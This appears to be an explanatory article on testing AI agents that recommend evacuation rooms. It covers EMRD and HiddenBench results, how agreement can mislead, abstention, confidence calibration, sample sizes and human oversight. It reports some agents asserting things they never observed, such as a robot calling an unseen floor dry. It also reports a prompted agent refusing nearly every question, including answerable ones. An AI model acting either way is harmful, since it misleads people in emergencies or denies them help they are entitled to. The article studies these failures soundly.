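A low local score shows that the agent's map held little information about the room it recommended, but not why. The agent may never have entered the room, may have looked in only one direction, or may have seen the objects and lost them from its map. Claude Opus 4.8 entered its chosen room in about 94% of runs, but its local score was only 0.34. The researchers sent it only the latest picture and replaced earlier ones with text summaries, which probably made it harder for the model to keep a full map.

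A low score does not mean that the choice was bad, since an agent can guess correctly. Even an agent with a high score may have chosen the conference room because of an assumption about conference rooms, despite having mapped every chair in it.

### What the furniture list contributed

La Malfa and colleagues changed the prompt for Qwen3-VL-32B to find out where the preference for the conference room came from. When they removed the furniture list, the agent chose the conference room in 27.5% of runs, down from 88.6%. Without the list, it named its starting room in about half of the runs, twice the rate expected by chance. It still chose the conference room in 76% of runs that started there, but in only 10% of those that started in the office area and in none that started in the entrance.

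Most of the agreement between runs that started in different rooms came from the list. It gave every run the same description of the whole office, and that description pointed to the same room wherever the run began. Without the list, the agent's choice depended on what it happened to see.

The list also seems to have prevented some bad choices. The agent never chose the kitchen in the normal runs with the list, but without it the agent chose the kitchen in 38% of runs, more often than any other room. A shared briefing can therefore improve the answers while making their agreement less informative.

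In another experiment, the researchers kept the list but added the same sentence to every room's description, for example that the room had two doorways or no hazardous appliances. When every room was given the same exits, the agent's preference for the conference room rose from 59.5% to 78.8%, although it should have weakened if the agent had chosen that room for its exits. Adding the same statement about open space or a central location to every room lowered the original 59.5% only slightly, to between 52% and 54%. La Malfa and colleagues conclude that the agent's stated reasons justified a choice that the furniture description had already determined. This is plausible, but the added sentences may also have changed how the model processed the rest of the description.

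Finally, the researchers replaced the room names with letters. The agent still chose the room previously labeled as the conference room in 13 of 19 runs (68.4%), and they concluded that the name wasn't the reason for the choice. So few runs are weak evidence for this. Even if the runs were independent, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 46% to 85%.

This result is even harder to interpret because the baseline varies. Qwen3-VL-32B's normal preference for the conference room is 59.5% in the comparison with neutral names, about 74% in the breakdown by starting room, and 88.6% in the comparison without the furniture list. Depending on which figure is right, neutral names raised the preference by 9 points, lowered it by 5, or lowered it by 20. Removing the furniture list, however, lowered it to 27.5%, which is a large drop from any of the three baselines.

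The researchers also report a significant overall test (p = 0.001), but it covers only the added sentences and leaves out the runs with neutral names. The separate test for neutral names gave p = 0.607. The experiment therefore found no clear effect of the names, though with 19 runs it could easily have missed one.

### Less agreement in the revised version

The revised EMRD used 16 buildings and no furniture list. Its agreement score measures whether two runs of the same model chose the same room after starting in different rooms of the same building. The baseline is again a random choice among the rooms each run had entered.

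Under the two memory conditions, closed-weight models agreed in 54% and 68% of pairs, compared with 21% to 22% for random choices. Open-weight models agreed in 30% and 36% of pairs, compared with about 21% for random choices, and neither difference was statistically significant. They may have agreed slightly more often than chance, but 16 buildings are too few to be sure.

Part of the difference comes from which rooms the agents had seen, because open-weight models mostly stayed near their starting rooms. Pairs of open-weight runs with stored notes agreed more often when both runs had visited the same rooms, but random choices would also have matched in 40% of those pairs, compared with 18% of the others. Most of the extra agreement came from choosing among the same few rooms.

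Qwen3-VL-32B and Ovis2-34B mostly converged on one room in the first version, while open-weight models barely agreed in the second. The furniture list is the most likely explanation. When La Malfa and colleagues removed it in the first version, Qwen3-VL-32B's choices also began to depend on where it started. But the buildings, the instructions and most of the models also changed between versions, so the list may not explain the whole difference.

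The first version showed that agents can settle on the same room across repeated runs without inspecting it, and that a description in the prompt can cause this, at least for one model in one office. Its claim that room names don't drive the choice has not held up, because the same Qwen model often followed a swapped name in the revised version's name-swap test. It seems fairly easy to prevent agents from recommending rooms they never entered, since they rarely did so in the revised version, which required them to name a room they had entered.

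High agreement in the revised version still doesn't mean that the choice was good. The score only compares two choices with each other, so an agent that always sent everyone to the kitchen would score 100%, even if the kitchen was unsafe.

### Five agents and two rooms

Simple arithmetic shows how much the source of agreement matters. Suppose five agents choose between two rooms, one of which is safer, and each agent picks the safer room 70% of the time. If their errors are independent, all five are right with probability 0.7⁵, or 16.8%, and all five are wrong with probability 0.3⁵, or 0.24%. When they are unanimous, the chance that they are right is

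0.7⁵ / (0.7⁵ + 0.3⁵) = 98.6%.

Now suppose all five agents follow the same prior, and the prior is right in 70% of buildings. They will always agree, but they will be right only 70% of the time. Adding 50 more agents with the same prior would not make their choice more accurate.

Real agents probably fall between these extremes. Suppose all five follow the shared prior in a fraction *c* of emergencies and judge independently in the rest. Then *c* is also the correlation between the errors of any two agents.

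| Correlation *c* | All five agree | Unanimous answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17% | 98.6% |
| 0.1 | 25% | 87.3% |
| 0.3 | 42% | 78.1% |
| 0.5 | 59% | 74.2% |
| 1 | 100% | 70.0% |

A correlation of only 0.1 between agents makes a unanimous answer nine times as likely to be wrong as it would be if the agents were independent. Agents that follow a shared prior always agree, while independent agents rarely do, so even at this low correlation the shared prior produces 39% of unanimous votes.

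The models also tend to make errors in the same buildings. In the two EMRD homes where the researchers' list included only a bedroom, consulting more of the models that favoured living rooms would probably have produced a larger majority for the wrong room.

### Do different models make the same mistakes?

Models from different companies might still agree because they make the same mistakes. To find out, researchers would need to give two models the same set of buildings, each with a known best room, and count how often both are wrong. Two models that are each wrong in 30 of 100 buildings would both be wrong in about nine if their errors were independent, and in 30 if their errors always coincided.

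Small correlations are hard to detect. A correlation of 0.1 would raise the count from 9 buildings to about 11, and telling those two figures apart reliably would take several hundred buildings. EMRD has 16, and its agreement score compares only runs of the same model. It is therefore still unknown how strongly current models' errors are correlated when they choose a shelter room, and it would be unsafe to assume that the correlation is zero.

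The first version didn't define a correct room, so we can roughly compare the models' choices but not their errors. If we draw one run at random from GPT-5.4 and one from Claude Opus 4.8, they choose the same room about 82% of the time. For GPT-5.4 and Qwen3-VL-32B, the figure is about 27%, close to the 25% expected from random choices among four rooms. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8 come from competing companies, so models from different makers can still have similar preferences.

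In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) found that teams built from a single model had fewer communication problems than mixed teams but more trouble recovering from mistakes. They suggest that agents running on the same model share blind spots and so don't challenge each other's wrong assumptions. This evidence is indirect, because the tasks included medical questions, finance and coding but no evacuations, and the study didn't directly measure the correlation of errors.

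### Agents that each know part of the story

So far the agents have answered separately. Letting them talk should help when each has seen a different part of the building, because one agent may know about a blocked door that the others haven't reached. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2026) tests whether agents share such facts. Its benchmark, HiddenBench, has 65 tasks in which each agent receives some facts that all the agents have and some that no other agent has. The common facts favour a wrong answer, and the agents don't know that their information differs.

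In one task, four agents must decide whether to evacuate people to West City, East Town or North Hill. All four know that West City lies across a bridge and has hotels with supplies, and that East Town lies beyond a tunnel and has shelter and volunteers. They also know that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill. North Hill's only shelter is a school with little privacy, so it looks like the worst option.

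Each agent also knows one thing that the others don't:

- The river is just below the bridge.
- A dam upstream will release water in a minute.
- A supply truck was heading for the tunnel.
- A massive fire has stopped the truck.

Together, these facts rule out the bridge and the tunnel. North Hill is the right answer, and nothing blocks its driveway. An agent that knows only about the river or only about the dam can't work this out.

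Across 15 models, groups reached the right answer in 30.1% of cases after discussion, while a single agent given all the facts was right in 80.7%. In one example, an agent agreed to go to East Town before anyone had mentioned the hidden facts.

People have the same difficulty, but to a lesser degree. On three tasks including the evacuation, human groups were right 38.5% of the time after discussion, compared with 60.4% for people with all the facts. Groups of GPT-4.1 agents were right 23.3% of the time, compared with 73.3% for agents with all the facts. Sharing all the facts could therefore have raised the agent groups' score by 50 percentage points and the human groups' score by about 22.

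HiddenBench doesn't measure how often a team would fail in an ordinary building. Li and colleagues designed the shared facts to mislead, and kept the automatically generated tasks only if GPT-4.1 usually failed them without the missing facts. The models tested also date from 2025 or earlier, and their results varied widely. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 67.1%, while GPT-5 Nano did not improve with discussion.

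Bigger groups generally did worse. Discussion improved accuracy by 35 percentage points in groups of three but by less than one point in groups of seven. The exact trend is uncertain because the larger groups worked on different tasks, and each size above four had only five tasks. Still, there was no sign that adding agents made the missing facts more likely to be mentioned.

The agents could use the facts once they had them. When the researchers made every agent disclose everything in its first message, GPT-4.1's accuracy on 18 tasks rose from 3.7% to 92.6%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's rose from 17.3% to 98.2%. Asking agents to share everything was less effective, and GPT-4.1 reached only 46.7% on the three tasks where the researchers tried it. Having a program collect each agent's observations and send them to all the others is therefore safer than telling the agents to share them.

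If the agents have seen too much to share it all, a fixed discussion format can recover much of the benefit of full sharing. Over two rounds, each agent states one or two relevant facts and gives a reason why the leading option may be wrong. Before voting, each agent summarises the strongest evidence and what remains uncertain. This format raised accuracy to between 73% and 80% for three models that had scored below 18% on the same tasks.

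Appointing a dissenter had mixed results. One adversarial agent in a group of four raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 23.3% to 49.2%, but cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 88.9% to 30.6% on the small set of tasks in that test. An agent that objects to everything can also disrupt a good discussion. Asking every agent for a specific fact against the group's preferred option seems more useful.

### Agreeing too early

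Pitre and colleagues studied this failure on a larger scale. They analysed 3,211 multi-round debates in which open-weight models reached a wrong answer, and compared them with 500 that ended correctly. They found premature consensus, their term for a group settling on an answer before checking it properly, in 71% of the failed debates and 20% of the successful ones. Reasoning errors were equally common in both sets of debates, at 35%, so the successful teams differed mostly in correcting their mistakes.

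The gap may be somewhat overstated, because an agreement is easier to call premature when the answer is known to be wrong, and the researchers built their categories from failed debates. However, they hid the outcome from the model that labelled the successful debates.

Many of the problems began in the second round, when the agents first saw each other's answers. Groups that started with a wrong majority corrected themselves in about a third of cases, while groups that started with a correct majority lost the right answer in about 9%. When only a minority started with the right answer, the group was more than twice as likely to suppress it as to adopt it. In a building, that minority might be the one agent that has looked into the meeting room and seen a fire.

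Most majorities that started out wrong stayed wrong after the discussion, so a final vote can largely repeat the first one. Someone reading a log of only the final answers would see five agents in agreement and not know that one had objected. The agents' confidence isn't a reliable way to spot these errors either, because Pitre and colleagues found that agents became more confident even when they were wrong.

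Increasing the team from three agents to seven didn't significantly reduce failures here either, although reasoning errors became less common. Letting the agents look up documents helped much more, cutting the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4% on two sets of questions that require combining several facts. Looking up a document is only loosely comparable to opening a door and looking inside, but both provide information that further discussion can't.

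### Teams on larger maps

A team also has to connect its facts to the layout. *When LLM Agent Teams Fail at Topological Spatial Reasoning Under Partial Observability* (Gama, Diguet and Ranasinghe, 2026) describes an experiment in which three agents moved through a network of rooms and corridors to find and defuse five simulated bombs. The agents shared a chat, and each could inspect only the bombs in its current room. The maximum score was 90.

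OpenAI's o4-mini, a 2025 reasoning model, got full marks on maps of 5, 8 and 16 rooms. Its average score fell to 83 with 53 rooms and to 20 with 100 rooms, where the team did not finish within the 100 rounds. Llama-3.1-70B scored 80 with 5 rooms but less than 7 with 53, partly because only 13% of its actions were valid. The spread of the scores suggests about three runs per map, so only the large drops are reliable.

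Despite the title, every agent received the complete map as text at every turn, and only the information about the bombs was hidden. The experiment therefore shows that teams can fail in a large building even with a correct floor plan. It doesn't test agents that each know a different part of the layout. Before it could plan a route, such a team would have to share what each agent knows, which HiddenBench's agents often failed to do.

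### When agreement is informative

An agent's vote for a room is evidence that the room is safer only if the agent would be less likely to vote for it if another room were safer. The independent agents in the voting example name a room 70% of the time when it is the safer one and 30% of the time when it isn't, so each vote multiplies the odds in favour of that room by 0.7 / 0.3, or about 2.3. Five votes for the same room turn even odds into about 69 to 1, which is the 98.6% probability given earlier. If an agent names the conference room 90% of the time whether or not it is safer, its vote multiplies the odds by 1, and a hundred votes from such agents leave the odds unchanged.

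For the same reason, agreement alone can't serve as an acceptance test. Testers also have to take the room the agents agree on, make it unsafe, and check whether the agents change their answer.

Agreement between agents can still be useful evidence if they gather their observations independently. Suppose one agent reaches the meeting room from the reception and another from the back stairs. Each takes its own pictures and answers before seeing the other's answer. If both report that the room is clear, it is much less likely that a blocked view or bad camera angle explains the result than if only one had reported it. But if both agents run on the same model, they may fail to recognise the same hazard. A smoke detector reading from the room, or a visitor who opens the door and looks, would help more because neither depends on the model.

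Agents that pool everything they know will tend to agree because they are judging the same facts, so their votes should count as roughly one opinion. But the forced-disclosure results in HiddenBench suggest that this opinion is better informed. A sensible order would be to record each agent's answer and observations separately, then pool the observations before asking for a recommendation. If an agent changed its answer after pooling, that would show which fact mattered.

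Disagreement between models can also be useful. When GPT-5.4 recommends the entrance because it is near the exit and Gemini 3.1 Pro recommends the conference room because it is away from the appliances, they are answering different questions, and a majority vote would hide that. Someone who sees both answers can ask whether people are about to leave the building or stay in it.

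## Testing an agent before anyone relies on it

Agents can agree on a room that isn't safe, so testers need buildings where they already know which advice would be harmful. They should also define failure before they see any results, because afterward they could choose a definition of success that the agent meets.

### What the agent may do and what counts as harm

The first document to write is a statement of what the agent may be used for. For the invented office, it might allow the agent to direct visitors to a marked exit in a fire, or to a refuge chosen by an engineer if every exit is blocked. The agent would then have to decline to advise on tornadoes and chemical releases. Without such a statement, testers may rely on a high score from the wrong task, such as using an EMRD score to judge tornado advice.

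The testers also need a list of harmful outcomes, ranked by severity. The agent might send people into smoke, tell them to wait when they should leave, lead them to a locked door, or delay them with questions. A single success rate treats all of these as equal. Suppose agent A leads people to a locked door in 50 of 1,000 runs and never sends them into smoke. Agent B makes only 20 mistakes, also in 1,000 runs, but 10 of them send people into smoke. B's success rate is 98% and A's is 95%, yet most people would rather follow A. Testers could catch this problem by reporting each outcome separately, or by ruling that no number of good runs can offset a severe error.

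### Changing one thing at a time

The earlier experiments suggest most of the changes a test should include.

| What the testers do | Failure it would catch |
|---|---|
| Use buildings the developers have never seen | The developers tuned the agent to particular layouts |
| Start the agent in every room | It recommends only rooms near its starting point |
| Change the hazard but not the building | It gives the same advice for a fire and a chemical release |
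| Add darkness and smoke, separately and together | It overlooks dangers that it would notice in good light |
| Block an exit, sometimes after the agent has passed it | It sends people to a door that it remembers as open |
| Score exploring, mapping, remembering and choosing separately | It names a good room by luck |
| Swap room names or reword the list of rooms in the prompt | It follows the name or the briefing instead of what it saw |
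| Put a fire in the room it usually chooses | Its choice doesn't depend on the evidence |

Four starting rooms, three hazards, three visibility levels and an exit that is either open or blocked make 72 combinations for each building. Spreading the tests over many buildings is better than running all 72 in a few, as the calculations below show.

Once developers have studied an agent's failure in a test building and changed the prompt to prevent it, further tests in that building no longer show how the agent would handle an unfamiliar one. Someone other than the developers should therefore hold back a set of buildings and use it only for the final test.

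### Comparing the agent with a sign and with people

The minimum baseline is a random choice among the available rooms or exits, which some models in EMRD barely beat. A simple rule such as "follow the marked exit" is a better baseline, because that is what visitors would do without the agent.

In a hypothetical test, testers stage 200 fires, and the marked exit is clear in 180 and blocked in 20. The rule of following the exit sign is right 180 times, or 90%. The agent is right in 170 of the 180 easy cases and 15 of the 20 hard ones, for a total of 185, or 92.5%. The agent is right more often overall, but it misdirects people in ten fires where the sign would have led them out. Following the sign by default and consulting the agent only when the exit is blocked would be right 195 times, or 97.5%, if somebody can tell when the exit is blocked. Testers can see this pattern only by comparing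 the agent with the rule case by case.

Testers should compare the agent with visitors who don't know the building and with trained wardens who do. If the agent does better than the visitors, it might help when no warden is around, but if it does worse than the wardens, it shouldn't replace them. Visitors should get the same pictures and time limit as the agent. Testers should also record how long each answer takes, since a correct answer may come too late.

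### When the right answer is "I don't know"

Some test cases should have no answer. If the agent hasn't looked into the meeting room and a visitor asks whether it is clear, the agent should say that it doesn't know, which researchers call abstention.

Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"*, showed 50 people videos of indoor scenes and collected 500 questions that they might ask a robot. The robot would have lacked the information to answer 32.4% of them. The researchers then built a test from 1,636 unanswerable questions and the same number of answerable ones. In one example, a user asks whether the bathroom floor is wet, and a robot that hasn't been in the bathroom answers that it is dry.

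People abstained on 91% of the unanswerable questions. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, abstained on 43%, while GPT-5 abstained on 22% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 1%. Gemini 2.5 Pro abstained on 86% of questions when the recording plainly lacked the information, but on only 4% of questions that could refer to several things, as "Is the door locked?" would in a corridor with four doors.

*The Yes-Man Syndrome* (Yeke, Temirel and colleagues, 2026) paired photographs of indoor scenes with 6,069 instructions that a robot shouldn't carry out as given, such as a request for an object that isn't there. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest abstention rate, at 39.0%, compared with 16.5% for a Google model made for robots. When GPT-5.4 failed to abstain, it most often picked one of several possible targets without asking which one the user meant.

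Newer models have replaced many of these and may abstain more often. But better reasoning alone can't be relied on to solve the problem, because in both studies more step-by-step reasoning mostly left abstention rates unchanged or lowered them. Yeke and colleagues suggest that a model finds more ways to construct a plausible plan when it deliberates longer.

Prompting has a much larger effect. Adding an explicit policy on abstaining and a few examples raised the robot model's abstention rate from 18.2% to 93.6% on a sample of 1,000 instructions. However, every instruction in that test called for abstention, so a robot that refused everything would have scored 100%.

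The test by Wu and colleagues can detect this because half of its questions have answers. When they gave a detailed prompt about abstaining to an agent that explores before it answers, its abstention rate on unanswerable questions rose from 27% to 99.5%, but only 49.9% of its abstentions were justified. The test has 184 questions of each kind, so the agent must have declined 367 of the 368, including all 184 that had answers. An agent that behaved this way in a fire would avoid giving dangerous directions, but it would be no help in getting people out.

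Training can also go wrong in ways the abstention rate doesn't show. After Wu and colleagues trained a small model on these questions, it abstained on 83% of the unanswerable ones, up from 27%. But a version trained on randomised pictures also reached 83%, and one trained on text alone reached 86%. The models had evidently learned to recognise unanswerable questions by their wording. To catch this in an evacuation agent, testers can ask "Is the meeting room clear?" in two runs, one where the agent has looked inside and one where it hasn't. An agent that relies on the wording will either answer in both runs or abstain in both.

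How cautious the agent should be depends on how much harm a mistake would do. If sending people to the wrong room is 20 times as harmful as the delay from asking somebody, and asking always produces the right answer, the agent should ask whenever its chance of being wrong is more than 1 in 20. It should ask less readily if the person it asks could also be wrong, or if smoke makes each minute of delay more dangerous. When the agent declines to answer, it should still give people something they can do, such as "I can't tell whether that room is safe, so follow the exit sign."

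### Knowing when to ask

An agent can apply a rule like that only if its confidence means something, and a language model that reports 90% confidence isn't necessarily right 90% of the time. The main statistical remedy is conformal prediction, which Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, adapted to robots that plan with language models. In its simplest form, it works like this:

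1. Collect situations for which people have marked the right action. Ren and colleagues used 400.
2. Have the model score every possible action in each situation, and note the score it gives to the right one.
3. Find the cutoff that the right action's score reaches in the desired share of situations, such as 90%, with a small correction for the size of the sample.
4. In a new situation, keep every action whose score reaches the cutoff. If one action remains, the robot takes it. Otherwise it asks for help.

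Suppose the cutoff is 0.25, and the model gives the main stairs 0.55, the back stairs 0.30 and the meeting room 0.15. Both staircases stay on the list, so the agent asks which of them is clear. The scores don't have to be accurate probabilities, because poor scores will just lead to longer lists and more questions.

Routes complicate testing because they have many steps. If the list contains the right move 95% of the time at each step and the steps are independent, it contains the right move at all of ten steps only 60% of the time. In practice the steps aren't independent, since one wrong turn changes what the agent sees next.

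In *ENCP*, Feliren, Asyhari and Saputra (2026) treat a whole route as one example. For each calibration route, they record the worst mismatch between the model's scores and the right move at any step. With 99 routes and a 90% target, they take the 90th smallest of these values as the limit. In a new route, the agent keeps every move whose mismatch is within that limit. If the new route comes from the same source as the calibration routes, the probability that the agent keeps the right move at every step is at least 90%.

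The condition about the source is the weak point. Feliren and colleagues calibrated their method in buildings that the navigation models had seen in training and tested it in new ones. In five of the six combinations of model and dataset, the share of routes with the right move on every list fell short of the target. The average share of steps covered met its target in all six, but that is an easier standard, and a person evacuating needs the right move at every step. An evacuation agent will usually be in a new building, and routes collected in normal light are a poor guide to how it will perform in smoke.

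Even when the guarantee holds, it holds only on average. A 90% guarantee over all buildings could mean 99% in small offices and 60% in hospitals, so testers would have to check each type of building separately.

Asking for help can greatly improve an agent's results, at least when the helper never makes a mistake. One navigation model reached its goal in 71.2% of episodes by itself. When a simulated helper supplied the correct move on request, the success rate rose to 76.9% at an ask rate of 6.4%, 91.1% at 32.3%, and 98.8% at 68.7%. This helper knew the goal and the whole building. Feliren and colleagues tested no human helpers, and a security guard looking at a smoky camera picture would do worse.

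Several groups are trying to make robots ask less often. *CoFineLLM* (2025) trains the language model to produce shorter lists of possible actions, and *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) estimates what the user intends before it applies the cutoff. *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) sets the threshold for asking by running complete tasks and checking whether they succeed. This last approach fits evacuation best because what matters is whether people reach safety. But all these thresholds depend on the cases used to set them, and none of these methods can make up for having no examples of fires.

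### How many runs are enough

An agent that succeeds in all 100 test runs could still have a failure rate of up to 3.6%, according to the 95% interval that Han and colleagues report for such scores. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* = 0.036 and *n* = 100, that chance is about 2.5%, the usual cutoff at one end of a 95% interval. For a perfect score in only 30 runs, the same calculation allows a failure rate of up to 11.6%.

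To claim that the failure rate is below some limit, testers need only the upper end of the interval, so they can use a one-sided 95% bound. They then need enough runs that an agent failing at the limit would get through without a failure less than 5% of the time:

*n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*).

For a limit of 1%, this gives 299 runs without a failure, and for 0.1% it gives 2,995. If one run fails, the testers can't dismiss it as bad luck and keep the same claim. A test designed in advance to allow one failure needs 473 runs to show a failure rate below 1%.

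These figures assume that the runs are independent, but runs in the same building aren't. If a glass wall confuses the agent when it starts at reception, the same wall will probably confuse it when it starts in the kitchenette. The within-building correlation measures how much outcomes in one building resemble each other. At 0, they are unrelated, and at 1, all the runs in a building succeed or fail together.

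With *m* runs in each building and a correlation of *ρ*, the design effect is the factor by which clustering reduces the useful sample:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*.

EMRD has 80 starting rooms in 16 buildings, five in each. If the correlation between runs in the same building were 0.5, the design effect would be 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3, and the 80 runs would provide about as much information as 27 independent runs. With no failures, 80 independent runs would put the failure rate below 3.7% with one-sided 95% confidence, while 27 would only put it below about 11%.

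More runs in the same buildings hardly help. Doing 100 runs in each of the 16 buildings raises the total from 80 to 1,600, but the effective sample only from 27 to 32. To match 299 independent runs, testers would need about 900 runs, five in each of 180 buildings. The correlation of 0.5 is an assumption, and testers can't estimate it from a test in which nothing failed, so the safest plan is to use as many different buildings as possible.

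La Malfa and colleagues account for clustering in their margins of error. They repeatedly draw 16 buildings at random from their set of 16, allowing repeats, and recalculate the score each time. The spread of those scores reflects differences between buildings, which a calculation that treated the 80 runs as independent would miss.

All of this applies only to the buildings and hazards in the test. Simulating fires in offices, however many times, cannot establish an upper limit on how often the agent would fail in a hospital.

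### When the agent changes

An updated model is a new agent, so runs from the earlier version don't count towards its sample. Even a model that is better in general still needs the test, as the results of the two Gemini models in the study by Han and colleagues show.

A short retest can easily miss a new fault. If an update introduces an error in 1% of cases, a set of 100 independent cases will contain no example of it 37% of the time, and a set of 299 will contain none 5% of the time. Running the old and new versions on the same cases helps, because the testers can look at each case that used to pass and now fails.

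Other changes call for a retest too. In the earlier experiments, a furniture list in the prompt, an extra description of the map and a program that stored the agent's notes all changed the results, even though the model stayed the same. A new camera or a different randomness setting could do the same. When a company rents a model over the internet, its contract should keep the exact version fixed. Otherwise, the maker could replace the tested model with an untested one.

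### Tests that don't hold still

In most tests, the rules stay fixed and the agent's information is accurate. *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026) introduces a grid game that breaks both assumptions. The agent has to collect three keys and leave through a door, but it sees only the 25 squares around it, and some of those may be shown incorrectly. Hazards spread from square to square. Conditions change every 25 steps, and after 100 steps the agent's own moves may become less reliable.

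The best success rate of any model was 50% in games on a grid of 6 by 6 squares, 42% on 8 by 8 and 38% on 10 by 10. The models included GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, which both now have successors.

Pezeshkpour and Hruschka also report that the ranking of the models changed with the size of the grid, though this may be partly due to chance. Each model played 50 games per size, so Gemini 3 Pro's lead over Gemini 3 Flash on the smallest grid, 50% to 48%, was a single game. Two of the five models did better on the largest grid than on the middle one.

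In the game, choosing a model by success rate alone would favor one that took more damage on its way to the door. On the middle grid, Gemini 3 Flash won most often, at 42%, but its average score in the games it won was −3.1, because hazards and penalized actions took away points. Gemini 3 Pro won only 28%, with an average score of 5.0.

In an evacuation test, testers can let the fire spread, close a door halfway through a run and give the agent one false sensor reading. Some runs should include all three.

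### From simulation to a real alarm

Testers can try an agent in hundreds of building fires only by simulating them. If the agent often fails in simulation, that is reason enough not to rely on it. Testers can also use the results to put an upper limit on how often it fails in the simulated situations, but real smoke, cameras and doors may behave differently.

The next tests use recordings of real buildings. Wu and colleagues used videos from scans of real interiors, and Feliren and colleagues used a dataset in which an agent moves between panoramic photographs. Real pictures can show whether the agent recognises a dirty glass door or a half-hidden exit sign. But a recording contains only what the camera captured, and nobody in it can open a door when the agent asks.

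In a staffed drill, volunteers follow the agent's directions through a real building with theatrical smoke and a few locked doors, while a safety officer stands ready to stop the exercise. A drill measures things that a simulation leaves out, such as how long the advice takes and whether people understand "the second door on the left". It can't reproduce real fear or establish that failures are rare. Even if 20 independent drills went perfectly, the failure rate could still be as high as 14%.

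After that, the agent can run silently during real alarms. It receives the live camera pictures and records its advice, but nobody sees the advice and the wardens decide as usual. Reviewers later compare the agent's advice with the wardens' decisions. A silent trial can reveal lost connections, slow answers and alarms the developers never imagined, without putting anyone at risk. The wardens may have been wrong, so reviewers have to establish what was safe at the time. The trial can't show how people would respond to the advice, including whether a warden would wrongly defer to it.

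In a silent trial across 100 buildings with two alarms a year each, collecting 299 alarms takes about a year and a half. Most of those alarms will probably be false, so the trial may show how the agent handles false alarms long before it shows anything about fires. It would make sense to let the agent advise people under supervision only after all of these stages, and a serious failure at any stage should send it back to simulation with a new test case.

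### No agreed pass mark

None of the benchmarks above sets a score at which an agent is safe to use. Yeke and colleagues warn against treating their results as evidence that a robot is ready for the real world. Feliren and colleagues let the operator decide when the agent should ask for help. The operator should make that choice using separate data and check it with human helpers.

Functional-safety standards set numerical failure rates, but for a different kind of equipment. IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, defines four safety integrity levels. For a protective function that is rarely needed, the lowest level means a chance of dangerous failure between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100 each time it is needed, and the next level means between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000. An agent that completed 299 independent runs without a failure would have reached only the boundary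 between those two levels. Meeting the failure rate isn't enough either, because the standard also sets requirements for how engineers specify, build and check the system, and these are hard to meet with a model whose behaviour nobody specified line by line.

ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report published in 2024, discusses using AI inside safety functions and using conventional safety functions to keep AI-controlled equipment safe. As a technical report, it gives information and sets no requirements, so an agent can't pass or fail it. Standards for robots would also apply if the agent moved among evacuees, but a robot can avoid collisions and still direct people to the wrong room. Because standards change, anyone planning to deploy an agent would have to ask the standards bodies and the local fire authority which ones apply.

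Until there is an accepted pass mark, the organisation responsible for the building has to set its own and publish it before the test. As a defensible minimum, the agent should do no worse than the exit sign wherever the sign works, and the upper confidence limit on the rate of each severe error, calculated by building, should stay below a figure the fire authority has accepted.

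## Human oversight when minutes count

An agent that meets the fire authority's limit on severe errors will still sometimes be wrong, and someone has to catch its mistakes before people act on them. Who can catch them depends on the agent's job. It may help people plan before an emergency, inform a trained person during one, propose a move for a person to approve, or direct people itself.

| The agent's job | Who can notice an error | What they have to go on | Time to notice |
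|---|---|---|---|
| Helps plan | Safety managers, wardens, fire authority | Floor plans, inspections, drills, past events | Weeks |
| Informs a trained person | Warden or fire officer in charge | The agent's observations, radio reports, their own knowledge of the building | Seconds to minutes |
| Proposes, and a person approves | The approver | Mainly the agent's display | The few seconds an approval can take |
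| Directs people | The people following it | What they can see around them | Until they reach the danger |

A warden who receives information from the agent still makes her own plan, so if the agent goes silent she is no worse off than before. If her job is instead to approve the agent's plan, she starts from its answer. When her display uses the same faulty map as the agent's advice, the two will match and she will have no reason to object. If the agent directs people itself, visitors have to catch its mistakes, though they know less about the building than anyone else involved.

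### Available time and required time

Fire engineers already work out how much delay is acceptable in a building by comparing two calculated times. CFPA-E's *Guideline No 19:2023 F* (2023), a European fire-protection guideline, defines the first, available safe egress time, as the time from ignition until conditions in a given space exceed the limits set for people's safety. The second, which the guideline calls escape time and many engineers call required safe egress time, is the time from ignition until everyone in that part of the building can reach a place of safety.

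Before people start walking, someone or something has to detect the fire and raise the alarm, and people have to understand the alarm and decide to go. The required time includes both this delay and the walk, and the delay is often longer.

BSI, the British standards body, gives the basic design principle that the time available for escape should exceed the time required by an appropriate safety margin. The margin allows for different kinds of fire and for prediction errors. An engineer also has to measure both times from the same moment. Cooper and Stroup's method in *Calculating Available Safe Egress Time (ASET)*, for instance, accounts for both the time of detection and the onset of hazardous conditions.

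Suppose the four visitors in the invented office have 300 seconds from ignition to get out. They need 240: 40 for detection and the alarm, 80 to react and 120 to walk out. That leaves 60 seconds to spare.

Suppose they wait for an agent that doesn't know the office. EMRD would allow it 40 steps to explore four rooms. If each step takes 5 seconds for moving, taking a picture and waiting for the model, exploring takes 200 seconds. The table assumes that the visitors are ready to leave when the wait begins.

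| What the visitors do | Added delay | Total needed | Left of the 300 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the exit sign | 0 s | 240 s | 60 s |
| Wait for 40 steps of exploring | 200 s | 440 s | −140 s |
| Wait for 40 steps and a 20-second approval | 220 s | 460 s | −160 s |
| Wait for 24 steps of exploring | 120 s | 360 s | −60 s |
| Use a prepared map and four checks | 20 s | 260 s | 40 s |
| Use a prepared map, four checks and a 20-second approval | 40 s | 280 s | 20 s |

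An agent as efficient as Gemini 4 Argon, which used about 60% of its action budget, would still finish too late (the row with 24 steps).

This estimate is a little pessimistic, because the agent could start exploring at the alarm, while the visitors are still reacting. The first 80 seconds of exploration would then not delay them. Forty steps would still leave the visitors 60 seconds short, but 24 steps would leave them 20 seconds to spare. The 5 seconds per step is also made up. A faster robot would give the visitors more time, and a larger building or a slower model would give them less.

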